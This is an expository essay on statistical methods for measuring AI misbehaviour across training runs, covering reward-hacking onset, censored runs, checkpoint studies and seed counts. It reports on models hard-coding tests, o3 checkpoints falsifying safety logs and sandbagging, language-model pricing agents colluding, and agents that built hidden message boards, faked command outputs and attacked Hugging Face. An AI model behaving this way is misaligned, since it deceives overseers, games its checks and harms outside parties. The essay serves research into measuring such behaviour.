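The measured hacking rate can also first cross the threshold early by chance. Suppose the true rate stays at 45% for 20 steps. With 256 independent rollouts per step, the measured rate would reach 50% at least once about 70% of the time. Requiring the rate to stay above the threshold for several steps in a row would remove most of these false onsets. It would also help with runs in which the model loses a hack and relearns it.

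A higher hacking rate before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Some policies that started with more hacking took much longer to reach the threshold, and some that hardly hacked at first learned the trick and quickly began using it much more. In the hard-coding task, wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at the start and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. The starting rate can still matter. Khalifa and colleagues held everything else fixed and saw a later onset when fewer of the imitation examples cheated.

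With the same starting model, the point at which hacking began changed with the problem order, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. More rollouts could make it begin earlier, as expected if a rare hack first has to turn up by chance. Hacking also began early when the easiest problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the hack. That fits the GRPO example above, in which a hack gained nothing in a group full of correct answers.

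Onset also varied a lot between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues measured this with eight recipes for the larger model, with ten runs each. They repeatedly split each recipe's runs into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict the median of the other. The average error was 23.5%, which includes one recipe with an error of exactly zero that needs its own explanation. For the others, the error ranged from 9% for the recipe with easy problems first to 45% for the recipe with the most hackable problems last. So if one team trains five runs and reports a median onset of 200 steps, a second team using the same recipe could easily get 150 or 250.

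They also built a simulator, SimHack, that predicts when hacking will begin under a training recipe without training a model on that recipe. For each problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other outcome. It samples rollouts from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules fitted to earlier runs. The update has a multiplicative part, like k in the simple model, and an additive part through which a hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others.

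| | Five real runs of the recipe | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 23.5% | 11.3% |
| Correlation between predicted and actual ranking of recipes | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The simulator was based on only ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe. Those runs used about 133 GPU-hours, while five runs of the larger model used about 245. A simulation could predict a recipe better than the recipe's own runs because five runs are a small sample, and the simulator can generate a hundred. Some of its remaining error is probably noise in the five runs it was predicting, because even a perfect forecast of the long-run median would differ from the median of five particular runs.

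Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to pick four problem orders that should delay hacking, and tested them with real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four ordinary orders. The models also wrote slightly more correct code before hacking began, a relative gain of 4.7%, so the delay didn't come from models having learned less.

Nearly doubling the onset, the step at which a run starts to hack, can greatly lower the reported rate even if every run would eventually hack. In a study with a fixed budget of 400 steps, doubling every onset gives the same run-level rate as halving the budget to 200. The tests of the new problem orders support the claim that these orders delay hacking, but a longer experiment would be needed to show whether they prevent it.

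### Runs that end before they hack

When a run ends without reward hacking, the researcher knows only that the onset, if there is one, would come after the last step. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. It is still informative, because 400 steps without reward hacking rule out more possible onset times than 40 do, but it doesn't provide an onset time to average.

In an invented example, ten runs use the same training recipe. Six start reward hacking, at steps 90, 120, 150, 210, 260 and 330, and the other four have not started by step 400. These runs give the following results at four possible training lengths.

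| Budget (steps) | Runs with onset | Mean onset, clean runs recorded at the budget | Mean onset, clean runs dropped | Median onset, clean runs recorded at the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 99 | 90 | 100 |
| 200 | 30% | 176 | 120 | 200 |
| 300 | 50% | 233 | 166 | 280 |
| 400 | 60% | 276 | 193 | 295 |

Both means are too low, and both rise with the budget. Dropping the clean runs is worse, because it removes the runs that went longest without hacking. Recording them at the budget keeps them in the data but counts them as if they began hacking at the last step. If the researcher extended training to 1,000 steps and the four runs stayed clean, that mean would rise from 276 to 516 without any new hacks.

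The median onset depends less on training length. At 400 steps, it is 295, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth onsets, and it would still be 295 after 1,000 steps. But it is stable only when more than half of the runs have an onset within the budget. At 200 steps, too few do, so the median equals the budget of 200.

Deng and colleagues record runs that don't begin hacking during training as if they began at the last step. Reporting medians limits how much this distorts their results, but it seems to have affected one of their eight test recipes, which used a learning rate less than half the default. The simulator and the five real runs both predicted this recipe's median onset with an error of 0.0000, and their errors for the 20th percentile were also zero. Ten runs with different seeds are unlikely to begin hacking at exactly the same step, so probably none of them had an onset and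 all ten were recorded at the last step. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator would still be more accurate, but both predictions are less accurate than the published averages suggest.

The same convention would instead make the 96.6% delay an underestimate if any runs with the new problem orders ended without an onset, because the true onsets in those runs would be later than the recorded ones.

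A Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard tool in medical statistics, uses censored runs without inventing onsets for them. It estimates the share of runs that are still clean after each step. Whenever one or more runs have an onset, the researcher multiplies the current estimate by:

**1 − (onsets at this step / runs still clean and still training just before it)**

In the invented example, all four clean runs end at step 400, so the curve matches the counts. It falls to 90% at step 90, to 80% at step 120 and eventually to 40%. The method becomes useful when runs end at different times, as they would if two of the four clean runs had crashed at steps 180 and 240.

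| Step | What happens | Clean runs still training just before | Estimated share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Onset | 10 | 90% |
| 120 | Onset | 9 | 80% |
| 150 | Onset | 8 | 70% |
| 180 | Crash | 7 | 70% |
| 210 | Onset | 6 | 58% |
| 240 | Crash | 5 | 58% |
| 260 | Onset | 4 | 44% |
| 330 | Onset | 3 | 29% |

The estimated share of runs with an onset by step 400 is now 71%. Counting the crashed runs as clean would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%. The curve includes each crashed run up to its crash, on the assumption that it would then have continued like the runs still training.

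That assumption fails if the reason for stopping is related to hacking. A researcher might end a run because its hacking rate has begun to climb. The run would count as clean up to that point and drop out just before the onset of hacking, which would keep the curve too high. A stability rule could cause a similar problem because it stops runs according to how they behave. Power cuts don't cause this problem because they are unrelated to hacking.

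The curve also ends at the last observed step. Four of the original ten runs had not hacked by step 400, and the curve doesn't show whether they would have hacked later, for example at step 450, or not at all.

### Successive checkpoints of one run

Large AI companies can't train a frontier model ten times to draw such a curve, but they can save checkpoints from a single run and test each one to see how behaviour changed during training.

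In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured *reward-seeking*, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards, in several checkpoints of OpenAI's o3. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because a model can skip difficult tests out of habit, without any thought of a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well if it believes its grader rewards good behaviour. In one example, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones.

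To measure this tendency, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers coding style A and the user or developer prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses style A minus how often the second copy does, so it is positive if the model sides with the grader.

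The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. The researchers also set other authorities against each other, and those gaps stayed small and fairly flat, which suggests that the growth was not simply due to later checkpoints being better at absorbing documents. In two tests of honesty, the model's beliefs about its grader made little difference at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one.

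Comparing two checkpoints from the same training run rules out some explanations that a comparison between two separate models can't. The checkpoints share a starting point, a seed and the training history up to the earlier one, so none of these can explain a difference between them. If the later checkpoint hacks its reward more often, and the gap is much larger than the test's error, researchers can say that the tendency grew between those two steps of that run.

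Ten checkpoints from one run can't show how often reward hacking would increase in other runs, because they all come from the same process, and a lucky early rollout may have influenced all of them. A curve of the hacking rate across these checkpoints also doesn't separate the effect of more training from the effects of other things that changed during the run, such as the mix of tasks or the learning rate. To test whether a particular change was responsible, a researcher could start several new runs from the same checkpoint, some with the change and some without.

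*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, and did not replicate the effect. This doesn't refute the result for o3, because the models and their training differ in too many ways. But the claim that reinforcement learning generally makes models seek reward now has one run supporting it and one against it.

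The choice of which behaviour to measure can matter as much as the choice of checkpoint. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined part of o3's capabilities training for *metagaming*, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common on both alignment and capabilities tests. A narrower behaviour, remarking that a task looked like an alignment test, rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests.

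Metagaming increased in a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, even though the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. More metagaming did not always come with more misbehaviour. In a test where the model can give a review board a false copy of its earlier answers, the rate of misaligned actions rose and fell with no significant net change. Successful reward hacking in the training environments remained very rare throughout this stretch of training.

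The words the model used also changed. The model increasingly used "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight from outside the task, and the researchers needed extensive manual reading to notice this. A keyword search built for early checkpoints could therefore miss cases at late ones, and the measured rate could fall while the behaviour became more common.

Later training raised some rates and lowered others. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities stage with the o3 model OpenAI released.

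| Test | Metagaming, end of capabilities stage | Metagaming, released model | Misaligned actions, end of capabilities stage | Misaligned actions, released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately failing a knowledge test | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The earlier checkpoint almost always falsified logs and the released model almost never did, so a study that tested only one of them would miss this change. The later checkpoint looks worse on deliberate failure, so a researcher looking for the most misbehaviour would have to choose a different checkpoint for each test.

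Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that log falsification may have dropped because the model learned to behave well for good reasons, or because it stopped putting its reasoning about oversight into words. Testing more checkpoints would show when the rates fell, but the researchers would still need a way to detect this reasoning when the model doesn't write it down.

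## What counts as one run

Any study that trains one model and asks it a thousand questions has the same limit as a study of checkpoints from a single run. If 400 of the answers are deceptive, the researcher can estimate precisely how often that model deceives, but has only one observation of what the training method produces.

A company about to release a model needs to know how often that particular model misbehaves, and a thousand of its answers are a good sample. A researcher who claims that a training method makes models deceptive is describing runs of that method, including runs nobody has done yet. Whatever a study counts as one case is its *unit of analysis*, and for a claim about training, that unit is normally the run.

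### How much information 500 samples carry

Many studies have several runs and take many samples from each. Samples from the same run resemble one another because they come from the same model, so they carry less information than an equal number of independent samples. The *design effect*, which survey statisticians use when they sample people in clusters, measures the loss:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

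Here m is the number of samples per run. The *intraclass correlation* ρ (rho) is the share of the variation between samples that comes from differences between runs. It is 0 if every run has the same underlying rate, and 1 if each run either always misbehaves or never does. The factor m − 1 appears because each sample is correlated with the m − 1 others from its run, and each correlation makes the average less certain. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

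With 5 runs, 100 samples from each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 500 samples therefore carry as much information as 500/30.7, or about 16, independent ones. If the measured rate is 40%, the usual formula for 500 independent samples gives a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. With 16 samples, the margin is ±24 points. Accounting for having only five runs to estimate the spread widens it to about ±34 points.

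| Design | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, 100 samples each | 251 | 46 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 runs, 1,000 samples each | 455 | 50 | 17 | 5 |
| 20 runs, 25 samples each | 403 | 147 | 61 | 20 |

At ρ = 0.3, taking ten times as many samples from the same five runs barely increases the equivalent number of independent samples, which can never exceed 5/0.3, or about 16.7. Spreading the original 500 samples over 20 runs nearly quadruples that number.

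When each sample is a yes or a no, ρ is the variance of the runs' rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. In the invented example from the first section, eight of twenty agents cheated in half of their rollouts and the other twelve never did. The variance of those rates is 0.06 and p is 0.2, so ρ is 0.06/0.16, or 0.375. If the researcher sampled 50 rollouts from each agent, the 1,000 rollouts would estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 52 independent ones.

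Real values of ρ can be much lower. The three seeds in *MLToolBench* had success rates within two points of each other, so pooling their samples would have done little harm. But a researcher can't estimate ρ from one run, and three or five runs give a poor estimate. The simple solution is to calculate one score per run and analyse only those scores.

### Nine runs and 126 ways to label them

Jose and Stastny (2026) did the analysis both ways in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a language model to cheat on coding tests and measured how misaligned it became in other situations. In four of the nine runs, the model had first trained on invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable.

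The error bars in their main chart pool the evaluation samples from all the runs in a condition. In Appendix B they warn that this can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis with each run reduced to a single score. (The appendix also mentions "per-seed" scores. Those seeds are starting instructions for an automated auditor, and have nothing to do with the random seeds of training.)

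The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher means more misaligned. To see how easily chance could separate the groups this way, Jose and Stastny used a permutation test. Suppose the documents made no difference. Then the label "with documents" is arbitrary, and any four of the nine runs could equally well have carried it. The number of ways to choose them is:

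**9! / (4! × 5!) = 126**

For each of the 126 labellings, the researcher calculates the difference between the two group averages. The p-value is the share of labellings with a difference at least as large as the real one. The four runs with documents have the four highest scores, so no other labelling gives as large a difference in the same direction. The reported p-value is therefore 1/126, or about 0.008, which is the smallest possible with 126 labellings.

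The test is two-sided, so it also counts large differences in the opposite direction. The largest of these comes from putting the label on the four lowest scores. This difference is smaller than the real one only if the fifth-highest score is below the average of all nine. The fifth-highest score is 0.36, so the nine runs must average more than 0.36. Otherwise the p-value would have been 2/126, or 0.016, even though the groups don't overlap.

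A tenth run wouldn't have lowered the smallest possible p-value. With five runs in each group, there are 252 ways to assign the group labels, but swapping the groups always gives a difference of the same size, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/252, again 0.008. With three runs in each group, it would be 2/20, or 0.10, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold.

When Jose and Stastny left out one of their evaluations, the p-value rose to 0.016 (2/126). In a similar comparison, with runs in which the prompt had described hacking as acceptable, it rose from 0.008 to 0.024 (3/126). The difference therefore remains after the change of unit, although nine runs can't produce a p-value lower than the 0.008 they reported.

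All four runs with documents appear to start from the same document-trained model, which the paper calls "the SDF model" (for synthetic document fine-tuning). If so, the researchers ran the reinforcement learning four times but the document training only once, which is a further problem that Appendix B doesn't address. The test then supports the claim that reinforcement learning from this model ends in more misalignment than reinforcement learning from the original model, but it provides only one case for a claim about document training in general. None of the other document mixtures they tried reduced the misalignment that was present before reinforcement learning, which is some evidence that the main model wasn't a fluke. A direct test would repeat the document training with new seeds and then do reinforcement learning from each resulting model.

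### Two agents in one simulation

Each run of a pricing simulation contains at least two learning agents, so a researcher could count either runs or agents. Kevin Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* counts both. Its agents use an actor-critic method, in which one neural network sets the price and another estimates how profitable that price will be. They settle in about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning.

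Frick trained 100 pairs of agents with different seeds for a fixed number of periods, then tested whether price cuts were profitable. The test first freezes both agents and lets them play for 50 periods. One agent must then spend a single period charging the price that would earn it the most against its rival's last price, after which both agents return to their learned strategies. The deviation counts as unprofitable if the agent that cut its price earns no more over 100 periods than it would have without the cut.

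Frick reports in the abstract that learned punishments made deviations unprofitable in "36% of simulations", so that high prices were mutual best responses. In the introduction, the figure is 36% of "agent-level deviations". The introduction is correct, because the notes to the results table show that the 36% pools both agents from every run. With 100 runs there are 200 deviations, and about 72 of them were unprofitable.

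High prices are *mutual* best responses only if neither agent can gain by deviating. The two wordings would be equivalent only if both agents in a run always got the same result. The same 72 deviations could correspond to very different numbers of runs.

| How the 72 unprofitable deviations are spread | Runs in which neither agent gains | Runs in which at least one agent doesn't gain |
|---|---|---|
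| Always both agents in a run | 36% | 36% |
| Independently of each other | 13% | 59% |
| Never both agents in a run | 0% | 72% |

So at most 36% of simulations could have mutual best responses, and the introduction's wording is correct. The paper later again describes the figure as a share of sessions, reporting "equilibrium play" in 36% of sessions with two agents and 30% with three. If the 30% also pools agents, the share of runs in which nobody gains from deviating could fall by more than this comparison suggests. If each agent's chance of best responding were independent of the others', that share would fall from 13% to about 3%.

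The choice of unit has less effect on the margin of error. Frick gives a 95% interval of 30% to 43%, based on resampling the pooled deviations. With two agents per run, the design effect can't exceed 2, so even if the agents in a run always agreed, the interval would widen only to about 27% to 45%.

The 36% is also not the share of runs in which agents collude. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, 41% of deviations were already unprofitable. An agent charging the competitive price gains nothing from a one-period change, so it passes the test without colluding. A count of collusive runs would have to require high prices as well as two unprofitable deviations.

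### When the weights don't change

Some newer pricing studies use an already trained language model to set prices. Its weights stay fixed, and only the text it receives changes. A run in these studies is one interaction history, from the first period to the last.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, started this line of work with GPT-4 in a market very similar to the one in the Q-learning experiments. In every period, each firm's model receives the prices and its own profits from the last 100 periods, along with the notes on plans and insights it wrote in the previous period. It then writes new notes and sets a price. Two histories with identical settings can diverge because the model samples its words at random, and an unusual early price stays in the prompts for the next 100 periods.

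Each run lasted 300 periods, and Fish and colleagues averaged prices and profits over the last 50. They did 21 runs with each of two prompts. One prompt repeated that the goal was long-run profit, and the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts and higher with the first. To compare the prices, they used only one of the two firms in each run. The firms react to each other, so using both would have doubled the observations per prompt from 21 to 42 without doubling the information.

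The researchers counted differently when they tested whether the model's notes affect its prices. They reset the finished runs to an early period, replaced one firm's notes with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars, and recorded the next price. With 3 sentences, 42 runs, 2 firms and 12 possible periods, this gave 3,024 observations. The average price rose by 0.039 (p < 0.0001).

Those 3,024 prices come from 42 histories, 72 from each. If ρ were 0.1, they would be about as informative as 370 independent prices. But the published test also ignores that each new price can be paired with the one the same firm originally charged in that period. Pairing usually makes a test more sensitive, so the published p-value isn't necessarily too small. Averaging the price change within each history and testing the 42 averages would solve both problems.

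All 42 histories also come from the same model. Another hundred would give a better estimate of how GPT-4 prices with these prompts and tell us nothing about other models. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt, again with 21 runs of 300 periods. The average price in the last 50 periods was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. For a claim about language models in general, this adds one observation. (They report in a follow-up paper that models from Anthropic and Google also price above the competitive level, to varying degrees.)

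Later studies have used other lengths and averaging windows. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) also uses runs of 300 periods, but it averages over all 300 and bases its confidence intervals on 20 seeds. The agents' prompts begin with an invented round in which both prices are within five cents of the competitive level. If prices then climbed steadily from 1.47 to 1.93 over the first 100 periods and stayed there, the average would be 1.85 over all periods and 1.93 over the last 50. Including the early periods therefore makes the study's estimate of collusion more conservative.

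Averaging over the whole run would have the opposite effect if the agents started with high prices. In a pilot experiment for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), new firms opened near the price ceiling in their prompt, which was above the monopoly price. An average over the whole run would include those opening prices, which the firms chose before they had any experience of each other.

A window at the end of a run can mislead because prices may not have settled. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) plots 300-round runs with three sellers. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 example, prices came close to the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there, so almost any window would produce the same result. In the GPT-5 example, a price war broke out midway and prices later recovered to above the competitive level, so a 50-round average would depend heavily on whether it included the war.

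Long runs take a lot of time, which limits how many a study can include. A run of 1,000 periods in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) takes two to three days, so the researchers did ten for each condition. Ten conditions therefore give as many as 100,000 simulated periods, but only ten independent histories per condition.

The pilot for *Sticky Collusion* saves computation by branching. It simulated five markets for 30 periods, saved them, and continued each one in several versions for another ten. Three of the markets had begun to collude, which gives 30 continued periods for each comparison. Both firms kept their prices in the collusive range in all 30 periods if neither was replaced, in 9 if one was, and in 1 if both were. Because the versions share a past, earlier differences between markets can't explain these results, but the comparison rests on only three histories.

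The count of three colluding markets out of five depends on how collusion is defined. Prices counted as collusive from halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels up to 20% above the monopoly level. Prices in the other two markets stayed above the monopoly level, so counting every market with prices above the competitive level would have given five of five.

### 700 agents on one message board

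The agents in a pricing run affect each other by design, but the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched on a set of hacking exercises in July 2026 were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

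That is 58% of the agents that communicated, but a far smaller share of all the agents launched (3.5% if, for example, there were 20,000). Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began joined it.

The 700 decisions were not independent, whichever denominator is used. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Another agent posted a working copy of the method, and hundreds then switched to the attack. They were reading the same board, many took assignments from the same few coordinators, and about 95% of the attackers were copies of one model. If no agent had found that method, the count might have been a small fraction of 700.

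The design effect shows that even a small correlation between agents matters in a group this large. With 1,200 agents, ρ = 0.01 leaves about as much information as 92 independent agents would provide, and ρ = 0.1 leaves about as much as 10. Estimating ρ would require comparing several separate groups, and this incident involved only one.

Whether to count 700 observations or one depends on the question. Individual agents are a sensible unit for describing the incident. For instance, METR found faked command outputs in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and that 7% helps describe what these agents did. If the question is how often a large group of communicating agents would attack an outside company, the incident is one observation. To get a rate, OpenAI would have to repeat the whole launch many times in a sealed environment, with a separate message channel each time, and count each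 launch once. The 700 attackers provide almost no evidence about what an agent would do without a message board, because they had all been using one.

Descriptions of the same incident can also use different units. METR attributes about 5% of the *agents* in the attack to the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol. A short summary with the same title by Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the 5% as a share of the *activity*. The two shares would differ if one model's agents ran longer or sent more messages than the others.

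The same records show another behaviour, building message boards, more than once. Agents were already using a board in late June. OpenAI wiped it on July 6, and two days later agents started two new ones about five hours apart. The agent that started the later board, where agents went on to organise the attack, didn't know about the earlier one. That makes at least three boards, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI had seen others in training since May. Those fell outside the investigation's scope, so nobody has published how many groups of agents could have built a board but didn't.

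## How many seeds a claim needs

A researcher who trains three models and sees no misbehaviour has learned fairly little about the training method. Even if half of all runs misbehaved, none of the three would misbehave one time in eight.

### When no run misbehaves

Suppose each run misbehaves with probability p, independently of the others. All n runs then stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

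**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

| Runs, all clean | 95% upper bound on the run-level rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

If none of n runs shows misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is close to 3/n once n reaches about 30, so ruling out a rate of 1% takes roughly 300 runs without misbehaviour. The bound applies only to runs that stop at the same point, so 30 such runs of 100 steps don't give a bound on the rate at 400 steps.

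Jose and Stastny report, from five runs per condition, that a prompt presenting reward hacking as acceptable keeps models that learn to hack from becoming broadly misaligned. The prompt clearly lowers average misalignment, but five runs are too few to show that it works every time. Even if none of the five had shown broad misalignment, the prompt could still fail in up to 45% of runs, at 95% confidence. One such prompt did work unreliably on the document-trained model.

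If some runs misbehave, the usual 95% confidence interval for the misbehaviour rate is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval. Its lower end is the rate that would produce a count this high or higher 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce a count this low or lower 2.5% of the time.

| Runs that misbehaved | Measured rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 5% to 85% |
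| 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| 8 of 20 | 40% | 19% to 64% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 30% to 50% |

The textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small counts. If misbehaviour appears in 0 of 10 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width.

### Comparing two conditions

Comparing two rates takes more runs than estimating one, because both rates are uncertain. The *power* of a comparison is the chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

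Suppose one training method leads to misbehaviour in 80% of runs and a modified version in 20%, and a researcher does five runs of each. Fisher's exact test, a permutation test for yes-or-no outcomes, gives p = 0.048 for 4 of 5 against 0 of 5, but p = 0.17 for 3 of 5 against 0 of 5. Only the most lopsided results are significant, and the researcher would get one just 38% of the time. With ten runs of each, the chance of a significant result is 64%.

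| True rates | Runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 12 |
| 60% and 20% | about 27 |
| 40% and 20% | about 90 |
| 30% and 20% | about 310 |

Showing that a safety measure cuts the misbehaviour rate from 40% to 20% would take around 180 training runs. I doubt anyone can afford that many for a large language model.

 Few research groups could pay for that with small models either.

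Graded scores carry more information than yes-or-no outcomes. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the standard formula for comparing two average scores with 80% power:

**runs per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²**

Here Δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds. If σ is 5 percentage points, it takes 16 runs per condition to detect a 5-point difference, 44 to detect a 3-point difference, and 99 to detect a 2-point difference. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test, as σ.

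The number of seeds needed grows with σ², so a set-up with less variation between runs needs far fewer of them. In one of Verma's comparisons, training a model in a compressed 4-bit format cut σ to about a third, and the number of seeds needed fell from 56 to about 7.

### Two outcomes and one average

The formula for scores works best when the scores cluster around their average. Many kinds of misbehaviour don't produce such scores, because in each run the agent either learns the trick or never finds it.

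Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, had a language model rewrite parts of reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept the versions that trained the best agents. On Mountain Car, the hill-climbing problem from the first section, each run of their best program either solved the task, scoring around −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. An early test with three seeds happened to include two failures and averaged −178.6. With ten seeds, the same program also had two failures but averaged −144.9.

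The three-seed average is little more than a count of failures. If 20% of runs fail and the others average −131, as in the ten-seed test, these are the possible results:

| Failures among three seeds | Probability | Approximate average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | −131 |
| 1 | 38% | −154 |
| 2 | 10% | −177 |
| 3 | 1% | −200 |

Li and colleagues therefore also report the success rate, which rose from 0 of 10 with the original algorithm to 8 of 10. Ten seeds were enough to show an improvement (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.0007) but too few to estimate the new success rate precisely. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%.

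An average can also make one lucky run look like a general improvement. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the average score rose from 6.8 to 964.7, a 141-fold gain. The three runs behind the higher average scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. Two of them did no better than the original algorithm's worst run, and Li and colleagues say the result shows a solution that only "sometimes trains".

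Sometimes seeds seem to lead to two different outcomes only because of when training stopped. *Eddeep* (2026), a study of software that corrects distortions in brain scans, trained one of its models with six seeds. Each run made no progress at first and then improved abruptly, after 4 to 12 passes through the data for most seeds but after 47 for one. All six ended at almost the same loss (the error that training tries to reduce). A researcher who had stopped at 20 passes would have reported one failure in six.

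The onset of misbehaviour can also differ between seeds. In their insecure-code experiment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for each run's last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Both runs ended up misaligned, but only one would have counted as misaligned if training had stopped at step 20.

### An interval for the average and an interval for the next run

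A *confidence interval* for the average shows how precisely a study has measured it. For the ten Mountain Car scores, the usual calculation gives roughly −167 to −123. With 1,000 seeds and the same spread, the interval would shrink to about two points either side of the average, but individual runs would still score anywhere from −200 to −120.

A *tolerance interval* is a range that contains a chosen share of individual future runs, with a chosen level of confidence. Patterson and colleagues recommend it for showing how much agents vary, and point out that it doesn't shrink to zero as runs accumulate, because it approaches the true spread of the runs.

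The simplest tolerance interval runs from the lowest score observed to the highest. For n runs, the confidence that it contains at least a share b of future runs is:

**confidence = 1 − n × b^(n−1) + (n − 1) × b^n**

| Runs | Share of future runs inside the observed range, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | at least 14% |
| 5 | at least 34% |
| 10 | at least 61% |
| 30 | at least 85% |
| 46 | at least 90% |

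A researcher comparing two training methods may need only the average across runs, but a company that plans to train one large model needs to know how that single run might turn out. Three small trial runs can't rule out most of the possible outcomes.

### How reinforcement learning arrived at its advice

Researchers comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms ran into these problems before anyone counted misaligned language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). This showed that five seeds could mislead, but not how often, because ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways and some splits will always look uneven.

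In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured how often statistical tests find a difference between algorithms when there is none. They repeatedly drew two groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested whether the groups differed. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test (which resamples the observed scores) gave a false alarm about 10% of the time, twice the intended 5%. Welch's t-test came closer to 5%.

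"How Many Random Seeds?" also works through an example in which two algorithms really do differ. Five pilot runs of each suggested a gap of 1,382 points, and a power calculation gave a 51% chance of missing a gap that size with five seeds and 19% with ten. A test with ten seeds detected the difference (p = 0.0037). The paper recommends using at least 20 pilot runs and then more seeds than the calculation gives, because a small pilot tends to underestimate the spread. In one of its examples, a bad underestimate reduced the calculated requirement from 17 seeds to 7.

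That advice was hard to follow once experiments needed a lot of computing time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) estimated that five runs on each of 50 or so Atari games would take more than 1,000 GPU-days. They ran five algorithms 100 times each on a set of 26 games that required less computing time, and found that a reliable median score needed 50 to 100 runs. Most published results on those games used three or five runs.

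Since few groups could do 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues proposed better ways to report results from a handful of runs. They recommended confidence intervals, plots of the whole distribution of scores, and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

The interquartile mean is a poor choice for misbehaviour. If 4 of 20 runs misbehave, it drops the five highest misbehaviour scores, which include all four cases. Patterson and colleagues (2023) raised a similar objection after seeing rare, catastrophic failures in nearly every environment they tested. In one environment, about 5% of runs failed badly, so ten runs would contain no failure about 60% of the time. They needed around 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

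Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were more pessimistic. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments and treated the results as the truth. They then drew smaller samples to see what an ordinary study would conclude. Telling the algorithms apart could take hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm on each environment. When every environment had equal weight, bootstrap intervals became reliable only above about 100 seeds.

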